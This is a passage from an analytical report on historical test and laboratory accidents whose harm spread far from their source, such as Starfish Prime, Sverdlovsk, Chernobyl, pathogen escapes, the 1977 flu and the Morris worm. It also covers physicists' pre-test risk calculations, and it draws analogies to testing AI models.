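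Counts of the damaged satellites differ. Hoerlin gives three and Discover at least six, one of them Soviet. David Larson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the American Physical Society that the test damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit, which would be eight. Some of the disagreement probably arises because the electrons wore down solar cells and electronics over weeks and months. A satellite could keep working for a time and then fail early, and engineers could not always distinguish this from an ordinary fault. Conrad, Gurtman and colleagues (2010), in *Collateral Damage to Satellites from an EMP Attack*, say that the trapped electrons caused several satellites to fail early.

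One casualty, the American communications satellite Telstar 1, went up the day after the bomb exploded and flew through the belt. It failed for good in February 1963, after Soviet explosions in space had added to the radiation. Clearing the area before the test could not have protected Telstar, because the radiation was still there when the satellite arrived.

Starfish Prime did harm over a greater distance than Castle Bravo, because its radiation belt circled the Earth. The harm was slight, though, because the belt damaged machines and no people were in its path. The same explosion would do far more harm now that thousands of satellites are in low orbit. Conrad and colleagues modelled a range of possible nuclear explosions and concluded that the trapped radiation would pose a serious risk to low-orbit satellites with ordinary protection. The harm a test does to outsiders therefore depends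 partly on how much they have within its reach.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began falling ill with anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials blamed an accident at a military plant that was mass-producing the bacterium, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. If the Americans were right, this was a production accident rather than a test. It is still relevant because it shows how far a very small amount of material can travel, and researchers reconstructed its path unusually well.

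Because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) based *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* on a list of the dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families, along with autopsy notes, gravestones and interviews with relatives. They found details of 66 people who died and 11 who survived. They could map where 66 of these 77 patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April, and 60 of those locations were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long. The strip ran south-east from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility, to the edge of the city.

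Weather records date the accident to Monday, 2 April, when the wind blew along the strip for most of the day. It hardly ever blew in that direction during the rest of the month. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, starting that day. The first people fell ill two days later.

Livestock died in six villages on the same line, the furthest of which, Abramovo, was 50 kilometres from the compound. Seven sheep and a cow died or had to be slaughtered there, but nobody reported a human case. Meselson and colleagues calculated that the dose in Abramovo was less than a tenth of that at a ceramics factory in the city, where 1 to 2% of the workers fell ill. About 2% of Abramovo's sheep fell ill despite the lower dose, probably because sheep are more susceptible than people. Nearly all the human victims were therefore neighbours of the compound,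 and the harm farther away was to livestock.

The release weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. It could kill so far away because the cloud widened as it travelled and reached more people, though at lower doses. In the team's model, the dose along the centre line fell by a factor of 40 between 300 metres and three kilometres, but the total dose across the cloud's width fell only by a factor of four.

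People also differ greatly in how many spores it takes to kill them. If 8,000 spores would kill half of those exposed, the team's formula predicts that nine spores would kill 2%. With a hazard like this, deaths may become rare far from the source, but there may be no distance at which the dose is safe for everyone.

Meselson and colleagues could not say what went wrong at the compound. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust pipe and that the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. He heard this from colleagues.

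There was time to limit the harm, because in the fatal cases the illness took up to six weeks to appear after exposure, and antibiotics can prevent it during that period. But doctors confirmed anthrax only on 11 April, nine days after the leak, and mass vaccination started in mid-April. An immediate warning from the military would probably have saved lives. Luck protected the city more than officials did, since the wind carried the spores towards open country and anthrax doesn't normally pass from person to person.

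### Whether Chernobyl counts

The test at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was meant to make the reactor safer. A nuclear reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, and if the outside power supply fails, diesel generators take up to a minute to start driving the cooling pumps. The engineers wanted to know whether the turbine could supply enough electricity until then as it slowed down. They expected an electrical experiment that would have little effect on the reactor.

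The operators let the power fall much too low and then pulled out most of the control rods, which absorb neutrons, to bring it back up. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods started to go back in, and the graphite sections at their lower ends pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which briefly raised the power there. In the reactor's unstable state, that was enough to start a runaway surge. Soviet specialists had seen this effect in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, but nobody had properly warned the Chernobyl operators. Explosions tore the reactor open, and it released radioactive material for about ten days. It had no containment building strong enough to hold the material in.

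According to UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee that assesses the effects of radiation, two workers died within hours and 28 plant staff and firefighters died of radiation sickness over the next few months. All of them had been close to the reactor, so an investigator who counted only these deaths would have recorded a severe but local accident.

The harm spread to outsiders as thyroid cancer, because children drank milk from cows that had eaten grass contaminated with radioactive iodine. In a 2018 assessment, UNSCEAR counted nearly 20,000 thyroid cancers between 1991 and 2015 among people who had been under 18 at the time of the accident and lived in Belarus, Ukraine or the four most contaminated regions of Russia. It estimated that radiation caused about a quarter of the cases among residents who had not been evacuated, with a range from 7% to 50%. Some of these residents lived hundreds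 of kilometres from the plant. Few of the cancers have been fatal. Prompt warnings about milk would have prevented many of them, because the iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days.

Estimates of the eventual death toll are much less certain. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the governments of the three most affected countries, projected up to 4,000 deaths among the roughly 600,000 most exposed people. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues projected about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000. Such projections multiply small individual risks by large populations, so the total depends heavily on how many people an analyst includes and on whether tiny doses cause any harm. UNSCEAR has declined to make such a projection.

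The best reason to count Chernobyl as a development accident is that the test caused it. The staff had put the reactor into a state that normal operation would not have allowed, and it would not have exploded that night without the test. Excluding Chernobyl because the reactor was already in operation would also exclude much AI testing, since developers keep testing models after release.

The case against treating Chernobyl as a development accident is that the reactor had been producing electricity for more than two years, and the dangerous iodine and caesium had built up in its fuel during that routine use. A new reactor that failed in its first test would have had far less to release. SL-1, the army prototype in Idaho, released very little beyond its building. Chernobyl is therefore good evidence that a test can trigger a disaster that does harm far from the site, but poor evidence about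 machines that have never been in service. For an AI model, the equivalent of the built-up iodine and caesium would be the access and connections it acquires through use, which can happen during internal deployment, well before release.

On 28 April, workers' contaminated shoes set off radiation alarms at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, 1,100 kilometres from Chernobyl. Rain washed caesium from the accident onto hills in Britain, more than 2,000 kilometres away, and the government restricted the sale of sheep from some farms until 2012.

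### Fallout that governments accepted

Worldwide fallout from nuclear testing differs from accidental harm because it came from tests that worked as well as from those that went wrong, and governments kept testing after they knew about it. American scientists were measuring radioactive strontium in food and human bones before Castle Bravo. UNSCEAR counted 543 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1945 and 1980, with a combined yield of 440 megatons.

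Officials discussed reducing distant exposure by increasing exposure near the test site. Willard Libby, a chemist who advised the Atomic Energy Commission and later sat on it, argued that firing bombs on reefs might be better for the world than firing them on barges, because coral debris would drag radioactive material down near the test site. As a commissioner, he had sand loaded onto the barges for the 1956 tests to increase local fallout. Kunkle and Ristvet report that the sand had no perceptible effect. The episode is still clear evidence that officials foresaw the distant exposure, so that exposure does not meet the definition of an accident.

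The average dose from fallout was small. UNSCEAR estimates that the world average peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts for the year, less than 5% of the about 2.4 millisieverts people receive annually from natural sources. By 2000 it had dropped to about 0.005 millisieverts a year.

A small average dose could still cause many deaths across the world's population. Radiation protection specialists commonly assume that the risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to dose, by 5% per sievert. On that assumption, the average exposure in 1963 gave each person about one extra chance in 180,000 of dying from cancer, or roughly 18,000 deaths among the 3.2 billion people then alive. UNSCEAR advises against multiplying very low doses by large populations in this way. If there is a dose below which radiation does no harm, the true figure could be close to zero. The fallout reached everyone, but nobody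 can measure how severe its effects were.

Public anger over Castle Bravo helped bring about the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The effects of nuclear testing became more local because governments moved it underground, almost two decades after the first test.

### What the forecasts left out

In all three tests, the harm exceeded the forecast because the people in charge had left out or underestimated something. This happened in the Bravo test even though the calculations were careful.

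| Case | What the planners missed | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo | Coarse grains falling from a very wide cloud, and the lithium-7 reaction | Fallout thinned out and lost radioactivity within days and weeks |
| Starfish Prime | The strength and lifetime of the electron belt | Electrons gradually escaped from the belt, and few satellites were in orbit |
| Sverdlovsk | Unknown, as no forecast has come to light | The release was under a gram and the infection was not contagious |
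| Chernobyl | Control rods that briefly raised the power | One reactor's contents, which spread out and decayed |

In some cases, someone had identified the hazard before the accident. Soviet specialists had observed the control rod effect three years before Chernobyl. Harold Plank, who directed the aircraft that sampled the Ivy Mike cloud, reported possible fallout from the stratosphere in July 1953, more than seven months before Bravo, but Bravo's planners treated the possibility as an academic question.

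Forecasters have also worried about harms that did not occur. Before the Ivy Mike test, oceanographers from the Scripps Institution warned that the explosion might set off an undersea landslide and a destructive tsunami, and an Air Force officer and an astronomer studied whether the dust could cool the whole planet. The test caused neither. Cases chosen because the harm exceeded the forecast cannot show how often forecasts are wrong, or whether they more often overestimate or underestimate harm.

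The limits in the last column did not depend on anyone's actions. Each accident released a fixed quantity of material that then decayed, dispersed or settled, so the danger eventually declined even where officials reacted late or lied. Sverdlovsk would not have had this protection if the pathogen released there had been contagious.

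## Escapes of things that copy themselves: laboratory pathogens and a computer worm

Unlike the anthrax at Sverdlovsk, a contagious pathogen can keep spreading from a single case, so escapes of such pathogens are the closest historical test of whether a small accident can do harm worldwide. In most known escapes, the pathogen infected a few people at most and then died out. The exception is the H1N1 influenza of 1977, which spread around the world. Human activity, probably in a laboratory or a vaccine trial, almost certainly caused its return. The computer worm of 1988 spread out of control in a similar way.

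Laboratory infections show what happens after something that copies itself gets out. Most are not development accidents in the strict sense, because the staff were diagnosing patients, teaching students or studying a known microbe, not testing anything new.

### Counts of infections and escapes

For *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) searched the medical database PubMed and three biosafety and outbreak-reporting sites for reports in English, Chinese and German. They found 309 people infected through laboratory work, eight of whom died. They also found 16 cases in which a pathogen escaped containment, and in 12 of these it got past the laboratory's outer barrier.

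Salmonella caused more than half of the infections. In the largest outbreak, 109 people across 38 American states fell ill in connection with teaching and clinical laboratories. Some were children living with someone who worked or studied in a laboratory, but the review doesn't count them separately, so its total of 309 includes an unknown number of people who were not insiders.

Of the 12 escapes past the outer barrier, four infected nobody and four infected between one and 11 people. The review gives no number for another three. The remaining one, at a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, infected 10,528 people with brucellosis in 2019, after the factory had used expired disinfectant. It had the most victims of any escape in the review, but it was not a case of self-spreading, because brucellosis rarely passes from person to person. Lanzhou resembles Sverdlovsk, where a production plant also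 released a large amount of bacteria over its neighbours.

Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, looked only at pathogens that could serve as weapons or need similar safeguards. They list 71 events, including a few deliberate attacks, from press reports, government documents and academic papers. Their search was not systematic, and the list has some mistakes. For example, they list smallpox under bacteria and seem to include one American accident twice.

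Both counts are too low. An earlier review of PubMed papers contained only three of the 71 events. Manheim and Lewis know of many others only because a campaign group, the Sunshine Project, asked American universities for their records between 2003 and 2006. Staff may not report accidents because they fear blame, and laboratories may not because they fear losing money. Researchers learned much later, from medical files, that the American biological weapons programme had 423 infections between 1943 and 1969. Where a disease is already common, doctors may not suspect that a case came from a laboratory.

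Under-reporting hides small events more than large ones, so it probably makes the typical escape look worse than it is. Countries that require reports find many more incidents. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) reports 361 confirmed exposures between 2016 and 2022. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports another 71 incidents affecting 132 people in one year. Blacksell and colleagues found only three Canadian infections in more than two decades. The figures are not directly comparable, because most exposures do not lead to an infection. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, American laboratories filed 639 release reports from 2004 to 2010. Eleven of these involved an infection,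 and none of the infected people died or infected anyone else.

The largest collection so far, in *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025* (Dhawan, Lim and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,126 incidents with 81 deaths and 148 outbreaks of at least five cases. Deaths depended mainly on how dangerous the pathogen was, while outbreaks depended more on how and where people worked, which is a reason to consider how far harm spreads separately from how severe it is. Incidents involving microbiologists and technicians were more often fatal, and those involving students, clinicians and researchers more often led to outbreaks. Outbreaks are more likely to be published than single infections, so the true share of incidents that become outbreaks is probably well below the 13% in this collection.

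### Three escapes that people stopped

Janet Parker, a medical photographer, worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham's medical school in England. She fell ill in August 1978 and died the next month, the last person known to have died of smallpox. She seems never to have entered the laboratory, and Manheim and Lewis write that nobody has established how the virus reached her. She infected her mother, who survived. Health officials isolated and vaccinated hundreds of contacts, and there were no further cases.

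In spring 2004 a graduate student at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing caught SARS, a coronavirus disease that had killed almost 800 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. She travelled by train to her home province of Anhui, hundreds of kilometres away. Her mother caught the virus from her and died. A nurse who had treated her in Beijing also fell ill and infected others. Blacksell and colleagues count 747 people exposed and 11 infected. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* traces four of the infections to the laboratory, so the other seven people caught the virus from someone else.

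SARS had already escaped from laboratories twice the year before, in Singapore and Taiwan. Each time one laboratory worker fell ill and infected nobody, although the two had exposed 158 people between them. The Singapore worker, a student, thought he was handling West Nile virus, but SARS virus had contaminated his samples. Of the six people who caught SARS in these laboratories, apparently only the student from Anhui started a chain of infections.

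The third escape harmed animals. A research institute and a vaccine maker shared a site at Pirbright in southern England, where both worked with foot-and-mouth virus. The virus spreads quickly among cattle, pigs and sheep but hardly ever infects people. In 2007 it probably leaked from old drains that carried waste to its final disinfection. The staff knew that an earlier treatment did not kill all of the virus, but nobody had properly inspected or maintained the pipes. Livestock on nearby farms caught the disease. Manheim and Lewis count four affected sites, but the final official count was eight. The government slaughtered the herds, and restrictions on meat exports lasted for months.

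Officials had effective tools in all three cases. A smallpox vaccine existed, SARS patients mostly infect others after they become visibly ill, and a government can slaughter cattle. Vaccination also helped end a smallpox outbreak at Aralsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, in 1971. According to a reconstruction that Manheim and Lewis cite, a Soviet weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea infected someone on a passing ship, who carried the virus ashore. The authorities quarantined thousands of people, stopped all traffic in and out of the city and vaccinated more than 50,000. If the reconstruction is right, this was a development accident in the strict sense, and a large emergency operation limited its spread.

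Influenza is much harder to stop. People can pass it on before they feel ill, and a new strain causes the same symptoms as an old one.

### The influenza that came back in 1977

In December 1977 the Soviet Union reported an outbreak of H1N1 influenza to the World Health Organization (WHO). Chinese scientists had isolated the virus that May or June, according to *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences*. The outbreak mostly affected people under 20. H1N1 had disappeared from humans in 1957, so most older people had some immunity to it, while anyone born later had none.

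The virus's genes were almost identical to those of strains from 1950. Influenza makes frequent errors when it copies itself, so after 27 years of circulation, a descendant of a 1950 strain should have differed from it at hundreds of points in its genome. Circulation in animals would not explain the similarity, because influenza mutates in them too. But a frozen virus doesn't change, because it doesn't copy itself. The few differences suggest that this one had left storage about a year before anyone detected it.

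Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, considered three ways people could have released the strain: an attack, a laboratory accident and a vaccine trial. Contagious influenza makes a poor weapon because its users cannot keep it away from their own population, though it could disable people who had no immunity. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of scientists on biological weapons, but it was also among the first countries to suffer from the 1977 strain.

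A laboratory worker could have caught the virus from a thawed sample. The virus was sensitive to temperature, which Rozo and Gronvall take as a possible sign of laboratory handling. The WHO ruled out a laboratory accident at the time, after talking to influenza researchers in the Soviet Union and China. Those researchers would have been at fault for any accident, so their denials are weak evidence.

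Some testimony supports the vaccine-trial explanation. In 2004 the microbiologist Peter Palese, recalling conversations with the leading Chinese influenza expert Chi-Ming Chu, wrote that the virus was thought to have come from trials in the Far East. According to Discover's *Preparing for a pandemic that never came ended up setting off another*, he described researchers exposing several thousand military recruits to live H1N1. The virus could have come from an insufficiently weakened vaccine or from live virus used to test whether the vaccine worked.

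Events in 1976 also gave researchers a reason to run such a trial. Early that year a swine strain of H1N1 infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and in March the United States began a national vaccination programme. *A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic* (Burke and Schleunes, 2024) starts its chronology of the 1977 pandemic with these events and argues that fear of an H1N1 pandemic helped to cause one. The timing fits the genetic estimate that the virus left storage about a year before its detection in 1977.

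In March 2026, Joel Wertheim of the University of California San Diego and his colleagues published new genetic evidence in *Dynamics of natural selection preceding human viral epidemics and pandemics*. They compared which mutations the viruses in seven outbreaks had kept and lost before they began to spread among people. A virus grown in dishes or eggs does not have to infect a person, so it can accumulate mutations that would otherwise put it at a disadvantage. The 1977 virus had this pattern, but the viruses behind the 2009 influenza pandemic, the West African Ebola epidemic and the 2022 mpox outbreak did not.

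Gigi Gronvall, who had concluded with Rozo in 2015 that nobody could settle the virus's origin, told The New York Times (2026) that the study was further evidence of a vaccine attempt that "failed spectacularly". James Lloyd-Smith, a disease ecologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, warned in the same article that scientists' samples capture only a fraction of a virus's evolution. The pattern also does not show whether the virus came from a vaccine trial or an infected laboratory worker, because both would involve laboratory-grown virus.

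People therefore almost certainly reintroduced the virus, and laboratory-grown virus was likely the source. A vaccine trial is the best-supported explanation for its escape. Kalyar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Origin of the H1N1 (Russian influenza) pandemic of 1977*, reached a similar view using a scoring method for suspicious epidemics. They found a high probability of an unnatural origin and thought a poorly weakened vaccine possible, but did not call their result definitive. The case still rests on second-hand recollection and genetic evidence. No known trial record identifies the strain, the place or the institution.

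The death toll is also uncertain. Manheim and Lewis put the infections in the millions. A figure of 700,000 deaths circulates widely, for example in the headline of *The 'Russian Flu' killed 700,000 people in 1977* (2021), a post on the American political blog Hot Air. That would be about 17 deaths per 100,000 people then alive. WHO estimates that ordinary seasonal influenza now kills 290,000 to 650,000 people a year. Some of those who died in 1977 and 1978 might have died of another strain if H1N1 had not returned. The strain kept circulating until 2009, and the usual figures do not include deaths in those later years.

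If the virus came from a vaccine trial, the 1977 pandemic was a development accident with worldwide reach. The vaccine would still have been under test and the recruits in the trial would have been insiders, but nearly all the victims were outsiders. The virus was mild for most people it infected, but it infected so many that the total harm was high.

### The unsettled origin of COVID-19

COVID-19 has killed more than 25 million people, by The New York Times' figure, so a laboratory origin would make it by far the deadliest accident discussed here. Official assessments conflict. WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens, SAGO (2025), found that the available evidence best supports an animal origin. It called the question inconclusive, according to Health Policy Watch's *Animal source most likely origin of SARS-CoV2 but findings inconclusive*, partly because China had not supplied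 information it wanted. In *COVID's origins*, published in February 2026, 23 of its 27 original members repeated that most peer-reviewed evidence points to an animal origin. American intelligence agencies are divided, and in January 2025 the CIA favored a laboratory origin, though with low confidence. The director of the US National Institutes of Health, Jay Bhattacharya, said in January 2026 that the scientific evidence made a laboratory origin certain. Wertheim and his colleagues found no trace of laboratory growth in the virus's genes, which counts against long cultivation in a laboratory but does not rule out an accident with a virus that researchers had recently collected from bats. Until better evidence appears, neither side of the argument about development accidents can count COVID-19 as an example.

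### How a chain of infection dies out

Epidemiologists write R for the average number of people whom each infected person infects. If R is below one, an escape that starts with one infected person leads to R new cases on average, then R², then R³. The expected total, including the original case, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The expected total is two cases if R is 0.5, ten if it is 0.9, and a hundred if it is 0.99. Isolating patients and tracing contacts can bring R below one, as in Beijing, but an outbreak can still grow large before it ends if R stays only just below one.

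If R is above one, the outbreak may grow large, but it may also die out by chance in its first few rounds. Let q be the probability that a chain starting from one person dies out. If the first case infects n people, the chain dies out only if all n of their chains do, which has probability qⁿ. Averaging qⁿ over the possible values of n gives an equation for q.

The answer depends on how evenly people spread the disease. If everyone is equally infectious and only luck decides how many people each one infects, the equation is

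q = e^(−R(1 − q))

For R = 3 this gives q ≈ 0.06, so the outbreak takes off 94 times in a hundred. SARS did not spread evenly. Most patients infected nobody, while a few infected dozens. A second number, k, measures this unevenness, with smaller values meaning that fewer people cause most of the infections. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues estimated k at 0.16 for SARS in 2005. The equation then becomes

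q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

For R = 3 and k = 0.16, q is about 0.76.

| With R = 3 | Even spreading | SARS-like spreading |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an infected person infects nobody | 5% | 62% |
| Chance that one escape dies out by itself | 6% | 76% |
| Chance that ten separate escapes all die out | Below one in a trillion | 7% |

These figures are for escapes in which nobody intervenes. Under SARS-like spreading, there would be a 56% chance that at least five of six escapes die out by luck alone, so the outcomes in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing are weak evidence of how good the containment was. A run of harmless escapes is also poor evidence that the next will be harmless. With ten escapes, the chance that at least one keeps spreading is 93%.

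After ten rounds, the average is 3¹⁰, or 59,049 new cases, whether the disease spreads evenly or unevenly. But fewer outbreaks survive when it spreads unevenly, so those that do are about four times larger on average. The harm is then concentrated in rare, very large outbreaks, which a record of a few dozen escapes can easily miss.

The equations describe only the beginning of an outbreak, because the virus later runs short of people it can infect. A self-spreading hazard is therefore also limited, but by the number of susceptible hosts in the world, which nobody at the test site controls. In 1977, immunity among older people protected a large share of the population.

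### Two estimates of the risk of a laboratory pandemic

Around 2011 two teams of virologists, one led by Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Such viruses are called potential pandemic pathogens, which Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, define as potentially very contagious, potentially very deadly and not currently present in people. The experiments started a dispute over whether anyone should create such viruses. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, argued that even a moderate programme of such experiments would put many lives at risk, and that researchers should show that no safer method could bring the same benefit.

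The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby then estimated the risk. They multiplied the chance that someone in a high-containment laboratory becomes infected in a given year, about 0.2%, by the chance that such an infection starts a pandemic, 5% to 60%. This gives each laboratory a chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per year of starting a pandemic. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethics paper, quotes a summary of their estimate in which such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. That makes 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory does this work.

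The upper figure follows from the inputs, but the lower one does not, since 0.01% of 2 million is 200. The 2 million deaths given for the mildest pandemic is probably a slip, because 20 million would make both the lower figure and the lower end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's second, per-worker estimate correct.

Fouchier used the same infection data to estimate one pandemic every 33 billion years, while Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate implies one every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years. The two estimates differ by a factor of 3 million to 33 million.

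Nearly all of this gap arises because Fouchier lowered his estimate to account for the special precautions in his own laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the record of high-containment laboratories in general, while Fouchier reduced that risk for each additional safeguard. Disagreement over how easily one infection turns into a pandemic can explain only a little of the gap, since even the range from 5% to 60% is only a factor of 12. The number of deaths doesn't affect the gap, because both figures measure how often a pandemic would start.

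Seven safeguards that each cut the risk tenfold would together cut it ten million times, but only if they fail independently. A single mistake could defeat all seven, for example if staff do not know which virus they are handling, as happened when the student in Singapore worked with contaminated samples. If the chance of such a mistake were one in a thousand each year, Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate would fall only about a thousandfold, to one pandemic in one to ten million years. That risk is still low, but it is thousands of times higher than Fouchier's estimate.

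Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure, by contrast, may overstate the risk from a careful influenza laboratory, which could be much safer than average. It also applies only to laboratories working with potential pandemic pathogens. The United States alone had 1,362 laboratories at the relevant safety level in 2008. If the figure applied to all of them, they would have started a pandemic at least once every seven years on average, and possibly more than once a year.

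A third estimate, by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, puts the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from this kind of research in the whole United States at 0.002% to 0.1%, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. The upper end equals Lipsitch and Inglesby's upper end for a single laboratory, so Gryphon's estimate is lower per laboratory if more than one does the work. It is still vastly higher than Fouchier's. None of the three estimates can be checked against the historical record, because the only pandemic likely to have started by accident, in 1977, involved an old human strain.

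### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell student who wanted to measure the early internet, released his worm on 2 November 1988. It got into computers by exploiting known weaknesses in common software and by guessing passwords. It did not delete files.

Morris meant the program to go almost unnoticed, so he tried to keep it from slowing the machines down. When a new copy reached a computer, it checked for another copy already running there. If it found one, one of the two would normally shut down. Morris worried that administrators would protect their machines by faking the presence of a copy, so he made the worm ignore the result of the check about one time in seven. That rate was far too high, and copies piled up until the computers were too busy to do anything else.

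The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines is a guess rather than a count. Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, later recalled being present when people came up with it. Someone supposed that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps a tenth of them. The claim that the worm infected 10% of the internet comes from the same guess. The worm certainly reached many institutions across the United States.

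Morris could not call the worm back. He considered releasing a second worm to stop the first but decided against it, the Foundation for American Innovation reports. At 2:28 in the morning a scientist at Berkeley posted a warning that the network was under attack, and minutes later a colleague at MIT urged people to disconnect. Teams at both universities disassembled the program overnight and circulated software fixes. Disconnecting also delayed messages about how to stop the worm, including an anonymous explanation that a friend of Morris had posted for him within hours of the release.

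The worm also ran on only two families of computer, both using versions of the Unix operating system. Other machines were immune, much as older people were to the 1977 flu. If every machine on the network had run the same software, the worm could have infected many more.

The worm meets the definition of a development accident, since Morris was trying out a new program and did not intend the damage. It is weaker evidence about tests that people try to contain, because he wrote it to spread and released it directly onto other people's computers. It does show that a program can spread from one test to many institutions faster than its author can react, and that a small mistake can be enough to make it harmful.

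The defence had depended on a few people who happened to know each other's telephone numbers. Officials and researchers met five days later to review the attack and agreed that somebody needed to be in charge next time. This led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team, at Carnegie Mellon University, announced about five weeks later. It had four part-time workers, some with no background in security. Similar teams followed in other countries, but much of the world still had none when the Melissa virus spread by email in 1999.

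## Calculations about disasters that have never happened

Computer scientists could learn from the Morris worm because the internet recovered from it. Nobody would recover from a test that destroyed the atmosphere or the planet, so physicists tried to rule out such disasters by calculation beforehand. Their case was strong for nuclear bombs and particle colliders, mainly because they could set upper limits from known physics or point to natural collisions far more numerous than their own. AI developers have no equivalent of either. The record of some 2,000 nuclear tests without a worldwide catastrophe is also reassuring, but it is still consistent with a risk of about 1 in 700 per test.

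### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, suggested that a nuclear explosion might set the air on fire. Nitrogen makes up nearly four-fifths of the atmosphere, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. If a bomb fused some nitrogen, and the heat fused the nitrogen around it, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, as saying this would be "the ultimate catastrophe".

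Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists satisfied themselves that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in LA-602, a report dated August 1946. They compared how fast very hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy.

The gain comes from nitrogen nuclei that collide and fuse, releasing up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) each time. The loss comes from electrons, which give off radiation when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of heating the next layer of air. The comparison reduces to one ratio:

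safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

If the ratio is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse at such temperatures, so the three physicists deliberately overstated the danger. They assumed that every collision between nuclei caused a reaction, that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV, and that all this energy stayed where it was produced. Even then, the energy losses "always overcompensate the gains", according to the abstract quoted by Inside Science.

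The margin shrank as the temperature rose, falling to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV. That temperature is more than 100 billion degrees, thousands of times hotter than the centre of the Sun. To keep a reaction going, a bomb would have to heat a sphere of air more than 50 metres in radius to that temperature, because a smaller volume would leak too much energy. This would take the complete fission of over a thousand tonnes of material, even if all the energy went into heating the air, and the physicists thought that at most 1% would. The bomb in the first test contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a larger fireball, radiation would also pick up energy from the hot electrons as it crossed the fireball and carry that energy away.

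At the end of the report, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still could not exclude a remote chance that some more complicated form of burning might sustain itself. They called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They also warned that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might be catastrophic worldwide, through the shock to the ground and radioactive contamination of the air.

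Hans Bethe, another leading physicist on the project, was similarly careful. He told a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely", Time reported.

The true safety margin was probably much larger than the calculated factor of 1.6, because the physicists had assumed the most dangerous reasonable value for every uncertain quantity. Castle Bravo later released about two and a half times its predicted energy, a larger error than a factor of 1.6 would cover, but that prediction was a best estimate.

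### Colliders and cosmic rays

A particle collider accelerates particles to nearly the speed of light and makes them collide. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started up at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, some people feared that it might destroy the Earth through one of three extreme self-spreading hazards. A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the planet. It might shift empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread outwards at the speed of light. Or it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself.

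*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, written for the laboratory by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, relied mainly on theory. A strangelet would be dangerous only if large lumps of strange matter were stable, tiny lumps lasted long enough to matter, a collision could produce one, and it had a negative charge. The reviewers gave reasons to think each condition unlikely.

They also used an argument from observation. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding with matter for billions of years. An earlier estimate by the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees put the number of collisions comparable to RHIC's at about 10⁴⁷, counting only those whose effects could have reached the Earth by now. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ over its lifetime. If 10⁴⁷ collisions have not tipped space into another state, the chance that RHIC would do it is at most around

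(2 × 10¹¹) ÷ 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

The Moon provides similar evidence about strangelets. It has no atmosphere, so iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei on its surface about 10²⁸ times without converting the Moon into strange matter.

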